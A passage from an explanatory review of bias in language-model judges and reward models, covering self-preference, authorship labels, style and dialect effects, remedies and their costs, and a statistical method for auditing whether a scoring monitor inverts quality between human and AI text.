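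Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had a bias of 31 percentage points towards its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 23 points against its own. The average bias was less than two points.

The subtraction accounts for how LongCat judges other models' answers, but not for how other judges rate LongCat's. If they like its style too, part of the 31 points is a shared preference. Separating that from LongCat's preference for its own answers would take a table of each judge's scores for each writer.

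*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) has such a table, and its result is the main evidence against treating own-model preference as negligible. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. The researchers compared the rank an answer got from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. For example, if an answer's own model ranks it 3 and the others rank it 4.2 on average, the bias is 1.2 places. This is the same comparison as Żatuchin's own-model term, measured in places instead of percentage points.

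All eight judges favoured their own answers, including judges whose answers ranked among the weakest. The average bias was 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). In simulated conversations with patients, the average bias was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

The results probably differ from Laurito's because the content is different. Two models, like two doctors, can give different advice on the same case, so a judge ranking medical answers may favour the advice it would have given. Product descriptions based on one list of features leave less room for disagreement. But this is a guess, since the models are also newer and the judges were ranking AI answers against each other. The measure also didn't use doctors' ratings, so it can't show when a judge was right to disagree with the other seven.

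### Yes-or-no criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges still favour their own output when they only have to check a list of objective requirements. They used requirements that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test, and measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed requirement as passed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own output by the rate for output from unrelated models. The ratio should be 1 if the judge does not favour its own output.

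On instructions like the comma rule, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was significant for only two. On code, most judges significantly favoured their own output. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It probably fails only the hardest tests, which are also the tests where a judge is most likely to miss a failure. Unrelated models fail many easier tests, so the ratio of 20 reflects difficulty as well as favouritism. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference remains after controlling for difficulty, but the ratio is not adjusted for it.

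Even a modest preference for a judge's own model can matter when scores are close. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, and the largest distortion for any model was about 10 points. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to this preference than criteria about accuracy. Judges still favoured their own model much less when they applied yes-or-no criteria than when they picked the better of two outputs.

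### Telling the judge who wrote it

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences. All ten models then rated the sets on a 7-point scale. Each model's choices still followed a recognisable pattern.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own sets higher on average. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's sets highly too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, the own-model preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. A second analysis, which kept all ten judges and let the preference vary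 between them, also found no significant effect.

The researchers then paired sets of similar quality and told the judge that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The same set scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect. Most raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for the others. On research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

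Other tests found little or no effect from labels. When Ansari and colleagues put the writer's name on each medical answer, the judges' preference for their own answers shrank by 0.094 places. Perhaps a model's name is a weaker cue than the words "your own", since a model may not know what its developer calls it. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed an earlier verdict about two answers, and describing the verdict as its own or someone else's changed its accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. That test labelled only the verdict, not the answers.

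### Disguising the author

If a judge picks its own text because it recognises the style, changing the style should reduce this preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer reading comprehension questions with a short explanation, then judge pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. The larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy fell more sharply when the wrong answer was their own.

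Replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own, and less likely to pick it when it was wrong. The same kind of change had much less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers, so the synonyms had not simply made the answer worse. This is better evidence for the recognition account than the original correlation.

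Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Own-model preference rose, although it should have fallen further. With no difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. In another test, they attached the judge's explanation to the rival's correct answer, and the three larger models became more likely to choose that answer. Style and agreement therefore both affect the choice, and disguising the author removes only the effect of style.

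Other remedies also leave much of the bias in place. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) rewrote both answers in one style, which cut own-model preference by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin's review. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. Among judges with a large bias, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% compared with scoring each answer on its own.

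Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict is less dependable. In the mathematics test by Roytburg and colleagues, this raised the excess for Qwen2.5 7B from 9 points to 19.

Developers can also retrain the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds misleading cues to pairs of answers while checking that the better answer remains better. The judge learns first from a teacher model's worked examples, then from rewards for picking the right answer despite the cues. This should help against any cue developers can identify and add. It is less suited to a judge that favours an answer because both make the same mistake, since there is no surface cue to ignore.

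### Replacing the judge

If recognition is the problem, the replacement judge should come from a different model family. Żatuchin reports in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own output. If a label causes the problem, removing the label is enough, without replacing the judge.

A preference for predictable text would probably remain if a different model did the judging. Language models learn from much of the same writing, so a passage that is predictable to one will often be predictable to another.

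If the judge is making errors on questions it can't answer, its replacement has to be better at the task. An equally skilled judge from another model family would remove only about 5 of the 39 points in Roytburg and colleagues' data, because it would pick the same wrong answers whoever wrote them. A stronger model should do better, provided it isn't one of the models being compared. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong judges often prefer their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers are right, but Mahbub and Feng's results show that strong judges can also be the ones that most favour their own wrong answers.

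Using a panel of judges can reduce the effect of any one model's preference for its own output. When Pombal and colleagues combined the votes of five judges from different families, own-model preference fell but didn't disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. But a panel can only cancel out preferences that its members don't share. All five judges in Laurito's study chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so combining their votes would still have heavily favoured those descriptions over the human sellers' own.

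## Reward models and the style of model-written text

Users can change a prompted judge's standard by rewording its instructions or switching to another model. A reward model's standard is harder to change because it comes from training on pairs of answers. Anything that distinguished the preferred answers in those pairs can affect the model's scores.

### Learning from pairs

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance of winning a comparison. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the version used for language models. If answers A and B to the same prompt get rewards r_A and r_B, then

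P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

With rewards of 2 and 1, A should win 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the reward model to lower this loss over many pairs:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected answer has a reward of 1, and 1.31 if the rewards are swapped.

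A reward model's training loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whatever the reason. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model given only the formatting would fit those choices best by adding log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, to the score of a list. Real reward models are also given the content, but they can still learn some bonus for formatting.

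In many training sets for reward models, models wrote both of the answers being compared. Human preference data is expensive, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers often have a language model choose the better answer too. One of the sets Malik and colleagues used contains 270,000 pairs of model-written answers compared by GPT-4o, so any bias GPT-4o has toward a particular style can pass into a reward model trained on them. Such a set also contains no comparisons between human and AI writing, so training on it doesn't determine how the two should score against each other, and a reward model could overscore either.

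### How an error spreads

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have a style that the reward model overscores, by enough to outweigh any other difference. If the system generates 16 answers, at least one will have that style 81% of the time, so users will see the style in 81% of the answers they receive.

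Errors also spread when developers train other models on the scores. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, had reward models score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Training on scores from a reward model called FsfairX made Llama 3 8B's answers 20% longer on average. When the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the scores, the answers became 4% shorter than before training, though the longer answers weren't necessarily worse.

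*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models tend to give substantially different scores to answers that people rate about equally on average. A model trained on those scores learns to treat the higher-scoring answer as clearly better.

### Leaning towards the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, known as its base model. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to text by their own base model. They collected answers from eight models to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Different reward models use different scales, so the researchers converted the scores to ranks. They then grouped the reward models by base model and compared the average rank each group gave to each model's answers.

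Each type of reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model or closely related models slightly higher than the other types did. The difference was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Comparing reward models with one another accounts for differences in answer quality, as it did with prompted judges. But without human ratings, the test can't show which reward models were closest to people's views.

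Using a reward model from another family is an obvious remedy, but it can make training much less effective. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. A Llama-based reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 raised the average only to 54.5, while a Tulu-based one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The Llama-based reward model was better at choosing among finished answers, so the difference in family seems to matter mainly in training. The cause is unknown.

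### Measuring sensitivity to a model's style

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured style without relying on who wrote the text. They used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each model m, they calculated how probable an answer was and compared the result with the other nine:

s_m = log P_m(answer given prompt) / length in bytes

Δ_m = s_m − median of s for the other nine models

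If s is −0.50 for one model and the median for the others is −0.56, then Δ is +0.06, and the answer is closer to that model's style than to the panel's. Fein and colleagues calculated Δ for 4,800 answers written by 24 models, then its rank correlation with the rewards from five reward models. These are some of the results:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B style | Llama 3.1 8B style | Qwen3-8B style | Llama 2 7B style |
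|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI (Llama 8B) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The correlations for each reward model averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. The largest single correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%.

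The correlations don't follow the base models closely. All five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not the base of any of them, and the reward model built on Qwen3-8B favoured Qwen3-8B's style no more than the others did. This suggests that reward models favour similar styles whatever they are built on. It doesn't contradict the RewardBench 2 result, which came from comparing whole answers by known writers.

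Fein and colleagues describe the rewards as contaminated by style, but quality could explain part of the correlation. Qwen2.5-7B is a stronger model than Llama 2 7B, and a stronger model may find good answers relatively more probable. The researchers did not use human ratings to separate style from quality. Subtracting the median also removes whatever makes a text predictable to all ten models, so the measure would miss a preference for AI text in general.

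### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated five features common in model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to increase it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that both carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on Skywork data scored it.

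The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. The vagueness result is less certain because three of the researchers supplied the human judgements.

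The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, and it was also the preference that matched people's most closely. The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it at about the same rate. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. Prompted judges, including GPT-4o, chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

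The jargon result suggests how a reward model can learn a preference that people don't have. In the Skywork data, when only one answer used jargon, people chose it 54% of the time. Jargon in real answers often comes with expertise or detail, and people may have liked those instead. But when the rewriting added jargon and little else, people usually chose the plainer version.

Preferences can also reverse between generations of reward models. Fein and colleagues tested how often reward models scored a correct answer to a maths problem above an incorrect one, both when the correct answer was about 170 words long and when it was padded to about 480. Padding raised the older DeBERTa model's accuracy from 50% to 84% but lowered the newer AllenAI model's from 81% to 56%. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected.

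### Dialect

Human writing varies in ways that preference data may barely cover. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from mainstream English into African American Language. Every model then picked the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. When "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one model switched from favouring a refusal to favouring an answer that gave a PIN.

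All 17 reward models gave answers translated into African American Language lower scores than the mainstream English originals. They scored a mainstream reply higher even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training on these rewards would steer conversations towards mainstream English. Some of the penalty may be for awkward translation, since speakers had rated the naturalness of one set of translation rules at only 3 out of 5.

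Human-written text gave mixed results. On 2,365 pairs based mostly on tweets, six reward models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant preference. The reward models had to score these texts without a prompt, which weakens the test. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found unstable preferences. Reward models scored isolated words found only in the dialect higher than words found only in standard English, but in full reasoning problems the penalty for dialect depended on the task and the model. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on dialect text is stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower.

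### Human answers against AI answers

None of these tests compares human-written with AI-written answers, and few studies of reward models do. The closest is *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), which assembled 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. Three of the datasets include pairs of human and AI text judged by experts. Skywork-8B, a general reward model, matched the judgements only 60.5% of the time, compared with 93% on RewardBench, the older version of Malik and colleagues' test. But it did well on two of the sets containing human-AI pairs, where prompted language models did especially badly. This is evidence against a general reversal in favour of AI text, but from only one reward model.

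Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs paired with versions that experts had edited. The best model reached 74% on the same benchmark. The edited version was always the better one in training, so a reward model could have succeeded partly by recognising AI style, much as the false-news classifiers did. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the reward model ranked several AI-written revisions of the same text, nine experienced writers agreed with its rankings 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores differed by more than one point.

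### What the remedies cost

One way to remove an unwanted preference is to add training pairs that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the results. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. The improvement was uneven:

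| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the changes for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Because the added feature is always in the losing answer, the method trains a reward model to lower its score for that feature wherever it appears. This helps when the reward model rates the feature higher than people do, but it risks overcorrecting for lists and flattery, which the reward models did not overrate.

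Other methods change how a reward model computes a score without retraining it. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones, then removed that component, as Huang and colleagues did with search embeddings. The AllenAI model's accuracy on the padded maths answers rose from 56% to 76%. Removing the directions for length, answer position and expressions of uncertainty together lowered the five reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

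The same method failed for flattery. On general knowledge questions, it reduced how often AllenAI followed a user's wrong suggestion from 50% to 36%, but it also reduced how often AllenAI accepted a helpful correction from 83% to 37%. Fein and colleagues classify sensitivity to model style as similarly hard to remove. Their evidence for this is weaker, because after they removed one direction, a simple classifier detected style little better than chance in four of the five reward models.

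Shinoda and colleagues compared three corrections on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to style. On its easy pairs the better answer also has the more elaborate formatting, and on its hard pairs the better answer is plainer. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character, while a regression estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that. The researchers' own method finds neurons whose activity tracks five features, such as length and bold text, and fixes them at their median values. It changes less than 2% of a reward model's neurons. The table shows accuracy for two reward models:

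| Correction | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard | GRM, easy | GRM, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 86.2% | 47.6% |

Without correction, FsfairX was at chance on the hard pairs and GRM was slightly below it, so formatting cancelled out the difference in quality. The regression recovered much of the lost accuracy on those pairs but reduced accuracy on the easy ones by a similar amount. Fixing the neurons sacrificed almost no accuracy on the easy pairs, but it barely changed the results on the hard ones.

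Training on the corrected scores involved a similar trade-off. When Llama 3 8B was trained on FsfairX's scores, the length penalty raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 38% to 44% but lowered its unadjusted win rate from 50% to 47%. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so neither win rate measures which version people would prefer.

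## How to test a monitor for inversion

An audit tests whether a monitor scores better work higher by having it score works that people or tests have already rated. A developer who corrects a reward model and then has GPT-4 Turbo grade the result has only compared one monitor with another. Most of the effort in an audit goes into choosing the question, the raters and the texts, because a mistake in any of these choices can create an apparent inversion or hide a real one.

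### Naming the quality

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. The raters tended to find the AI versions clearer and more exciting. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some clearly favoured the human originals and others the AI versions. A monitor that scored the AI versions higher would mostly be right about clarity, but we can't tell from these ratings whether it would be right about trustworthiness.

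The auditor should write down the quality being tested as a question before seeing any scores, and give the raters and the monitor that same question. In the résumé study, people and models answered different questions, so they could disagree without either being wrong. If users take a score to mean several things, each meaning needs its own question and result.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

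In a 2025 study of AI imitations of single authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that experts and ordinary readers can give opposite answers to the same question. Twenty-eight writers from American master's programmes in creative writing produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, and three AI models did the same from identical instructions. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which were AI-written. No writer judged their own work.

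The trained writers chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. (The study's odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82, look more extreme than ordinary odds because they divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text.) A monitor that picked the AI excerpt in 57% of pairs would match the general readers' overall rate but overscore AI text by about 30 percentage points by the trained writers' standard.

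The trained writers agreed with one another more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't establish that the trained writers were correct and the general readers careless. The same 28 trained writers had written the human excerpts, so their verdicts may partly reflect a taste they share with the other writers. There is another reason for caution in *The Reader is the Metric*, where Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) modelled the preferences of 101 readers across five collections of human and AI stories and found two broad groups. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in feeling. Experts and lay readers had mostly rated different collections, so some of this difference may come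 from the stories.

The sensible raters to use are the people whose judgement the score replaces, such as editors for a literary magazine or shoppers for a tool that selects product descriptions. When raters agree as little as the general readers did, the auditor also needs many of them per pair, because one rater's choice is close to noise. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 19 general readers for each pair.

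The standard also has to cover the kinds of AI text that the monitor will check. After ChatGPT was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, trained writers chose its excerpts 58% of the time and general readers chose them 70% of the time. By the trained writers' standard, a monitor that always favoured AI text would have been mostly wrong before the fine-tuning and mostly right after it.

### How much agreement to expect

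A monitor can't agree with everyone when people disagree among themselves. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the language-model judge GPT-5.5 matched 68% of individual experts' verdicts on pairs of AI-written research reports, while two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. But the study used only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for the judge's agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no better than a typical expert.

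The ceiling also varies with the question. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 expert comparisons of literature reviews written by people and AI systems. Experts agreed 86% of the time on which review was more useful overall, but only 56% of the time on which made better research suggestions.

Using a second AI model as the reference standard is a mistake, although it is cheap, because two models can agree by making the same errors. In these data, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two judges from different companies, agreed with each other on overall usefulness about 75% of the time, but Qwen3 agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. Counting expert ties as half right lowers the 61% figure somewhat.

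### Test suites and the code-judging study

For program code, a test suite can replace human raters and avoid disagreements about taste, but the tests need checking too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) started with 460 programming problems, each with tests and a human-written solution. In 59 cases the human solution failed its own tests. In another 27, the tests accepted an empty function or one that returned a fixed value. The researchers dropped these, leaving 374 problems.

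Eight language models then wrote solutions and judged whether each function, human or AI, was correct. For each judge and each source of code, Crupi and colleagues calculated a bias coefficient:

bias = (functions the judge accepted − functions that passed the tests) / all functions judged

On the Java problems, the eight judges had an average coefficient of −0.37 for human code and between +0.32 and +0.42 for code from each model. Much of this large apparent bias towards AI code could come from how the functions were selected. All the human functions passed their tests, so the coefficient for human code could never rise above zero. Many of the AI functions failed, so the judges had many chances to wrongly accept code, which raises the coefficient.

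If a judge accepts 70% of all functions at random and every human function passes, its coefficient for human code is 0.70 − 1.00 = −0.30. If 30% of the AI functions pass, its coefficient for AI code is 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40. These values are close to the real ones, even though the judge's decisions don't depend on who wrote the code.

Comparing only correct functions is fairer. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human Java functions but only 28% of all Java functions that passed, human and AI combined, so it must have rejected correct AI functions less often than correct human ones. This gap may still reflect problem difficulty, since the human solutions cover every problem while the models probably solved mostly the easier ones. Using only problems where both the human and AI versions pass would remove that difference in difficulty.

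A coefficient of zero doesn't rule out inversion either. Crupi and colleagues give the example of a judge that gets all ten functions wrong, accepting the five that fail and rejecting the five that pass. The number it accepts equals the number that pass, so the coefficient is zero even though the signal is completely inverted.

### Building the pairs

The two versions in each matched pair should follow the same brief and be about the same length. The AI versions should come from several current models, including the monitor's own if the monitor is a language model. A permutation test like Żatuchin's can then separate a preference for the monitor's own model from a shared preference for AI text. For a plagiarism checker, neither version should already be in the index, or the human texts will match their own indexed copies.

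Raters should not know who wrote what, because people's feelings about AI writing can affect their ratings. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) paired human and AI excerpts with the same content, and hid authorship from all 28 expert and 131 lay judges for this reason. Raters may still recognize the model's style. Most participants in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* guessed which version was the model's, though without much confidence. An auditor can ask raters to guess the author after each rating and check whether the result also holds among those who guessed wrong.

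A language-model judge should see every pair in both orders. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on pairs of AI-written code, using developers' own choices as the standard. On coding questions from a chatbot, a specialised judge called Selene 1 matched the developer in 67% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. Across all pairs the figure was 24%, apparently because a changed verdict counted as an error. If so, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only about 36% of pairs, and a report that gave only the 67% figure would leave out the rest.

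Other judges are steadier, but the effect hasn't disappeared. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers. They also report that, in an experiment where judges debated each other, their software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict and did not count how often this happened. They treat the debate results as only suggestive because of this fault. An auditor should keep the judge's raw responses and report changed and unreadable verdicts separately.

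### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose experts compare 200 pairs and prefer the AI version in 90 and the human version in 110. The monitor picks the AI version in 73 of the 90 pairs where the experts preferred it. In the 110 pairs where they preferred the human version, the monitor picks the AI version in 77 and the human version in 33. It agrees with the experts on 73 + 33 = 106 of the 200 pairs, or 53%.

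That figure suggests a monitor that might as well toss a coin. Where the human version is better, it agrees with the experts only 30% of the time, which looks like an inverted signal. Neither figure separates how often the monitor picks AI text from whether it picks AI text at the right times. Two differences do:

tilt = monitor's share of AI picks − experts' share = 75% − 45% = 30 points

signal = share of AI picks when AI is better − share when human is better = 81% − 70% = 11 points

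The second measure is Youden's J, which comes from medical testing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting it for language-model judges. J is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for an inverted one.

The monitor in the example picks AI text far too often, but it is not inverted, because it picks the AI version slightly more often when that version is better. Reversing all its verdicts would lower its agreement with the experts from 53% to 47%.

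The same 200 pairs could give quite different results:

| Monitor | AI picks when AI is better (of 90) | AI picks when human is better (of 110) | Agreement | Tilt (points) | Signal (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 73 | 77 | 53% | +30 | +11 (−1 to +23) |
| No signal | 68 | 82 | 48% | +30 | +1 (−11 to +13) |
| Inverted, with tilt | 56 | 94 | 36% | +30 | −23 (−35 to −11) |
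| Inverted, without tilt | 30 | 60 | 40% | 0 | −21 (−35 to −8) |

An audit that counted only AI picks would not distinguish the first three monitors, because each picks AI text 150 times. It would also not reveal the problem with the last monitor, which picks AI text exactly as often as the experts do but tends to choose the worse version.

### Adding intervals

The intervals in the table come from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions. If p₁ is the share of AI picks among the n₁ pairs where AI is better, and p₂ is the share among the n₂ pairs where the human version is better, then

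standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In the worked example, the standard error is 0.060. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the signal could be anywhere from −1 to +23 points. The data are strong evidence against a large inversion, but they don't quite show that the monitor has any signal. One more AI pick in the right group and one fewer in the wrong group (74 and 76) would lift the whole interval above zero, so whether the interval includes zero shouldn't carry much weight here. Detecting a true signal of 11 points four times out of five would take about 460 pairs.

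If the total stays at 150 AI picks, the signal is negative when the monitor picks AI in 67 or fewer of the 90 pairs where AI is better. The interval is entirely below zero when the monitor picks AI in 61 or fewer of those pairs, and therefore in at least 89 of the other 110.

The tilt is much more certain. The monitor picks the AI version against the experts' choice in 77 of the 200 pairs, and the human version against their choice in 17. The difference is 60 pairs, or 30 percentage points, with an interval of 21 to 39 points, so the monitor clearly overscores AI text. A reversal between sources is less clear, because the experts may have no overall preference. They preferred the human version in 55% of pairs, with an interval of 48% to 62%.

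These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If ten pairs share a prompt, they provide less information than ten unrelated pairs, so the auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

### Results by source

*LitReview Arena* gives a real example of strong tilt in judging literature reviews. The researchers turned pairwise choices into chess-style ratings for human drafts and nine AI systems. Experts ranked the human drafts first for overall usefulness, and the AI systems won only 23% of their decisive matches against them. Qwen3 ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten, with a rating of 310, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2.

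In the terms used here, this is a reversal between sources, though Zhao and colleagues call it an inversion. Qwen3 ranked the nine AI systems almost as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.97 based on the published ratings. Adding the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64 (the paper reports 0.47). Flipping Qwen3's ranking would move the human drafts up to third but put the worst AI systems above the best.

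An audit should therefore report how well the monitor ranks AI works among themselves and human works among themselves, and how it compares the two groups. The 200 pairs in the worked example cover only the comparison between groups. To test the rankings within each group, the auditor needs pairs in which both works are human or both are AI, or individual scores to correlate with expert ratings within each group. The groups should also contain works of similar quality, because leniency towards weak papers can look like favouritism towards AI, as it did in peer review.

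### When very bad cases make a metric look sound

A correlation within one source can still mislead if a few works are much worse than the rest. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, the study of translations of Galen, shows how. Three language models each translated ten passages from a book about bodily mixtures and ten from a book of drug recipes. Experts started each translation at 100 and subtracted points for errors, adjusted for length. They subtracted 25 times as many points for a critical error as for a minor one.

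Across all 60 translations, the metric BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words with those in a reference translation, had a correlation of 0.75 with the experts' scores. The two books give very different results:

| Text | Average expert score | Spread (standard deviation) | Correlation with BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| On mixtures | 95.2 | 4.8 | −0.10 |
| Drug recipes | 79.9 | 26.2 | +0.85 |
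| Both | | | +0.75 |

Two recipe passages full of rare mineral and plant names led to disastrous translations, one of which scored zero. BERTScore tended to score these lower, which accounts for much of the high correlation. It didn't help in choosing among the good translations of the other book. With 30 translations, a correlation of −0.10 can't be distinguished from zero, so this result shows a loss of signal within a narrow range of quality, not an inversion.

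Even very bad translations don't always get much lower scores from a metric. On the drug recipes, the experts' scores for the two worst passages averaged 57 points below those for the rest, but the average score from the metric COMET fell only from 77.3 to 72.5. The translation that the experts had scored at zero got 73.3 from COMET. A user who didn't know COMET's usual scores for good translations would have no reason to be alarmed.

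An auditor can check whether a few extreme works are driving the correlation by plotting the scores and recalculating it without them. Rank correlations also help, because they count a very bad work only as last place, however bad it is. For BERTScore, the rank correlation across all 60 translations was 0.43.

Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, the judge DeepSeek V4-Pro correlated better with human raters than they did with one another, but it exaggerated the differences, scoring the best models too high and the worst too low. If people give three works 4, 5 and 6 and a judge gives them 2, 5 and 8, the correlation is perfect but the gaps are three times too large. When AI work is at the top and human work at the bottom, this stretching gives the AI work too high a score.

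### When a model changes

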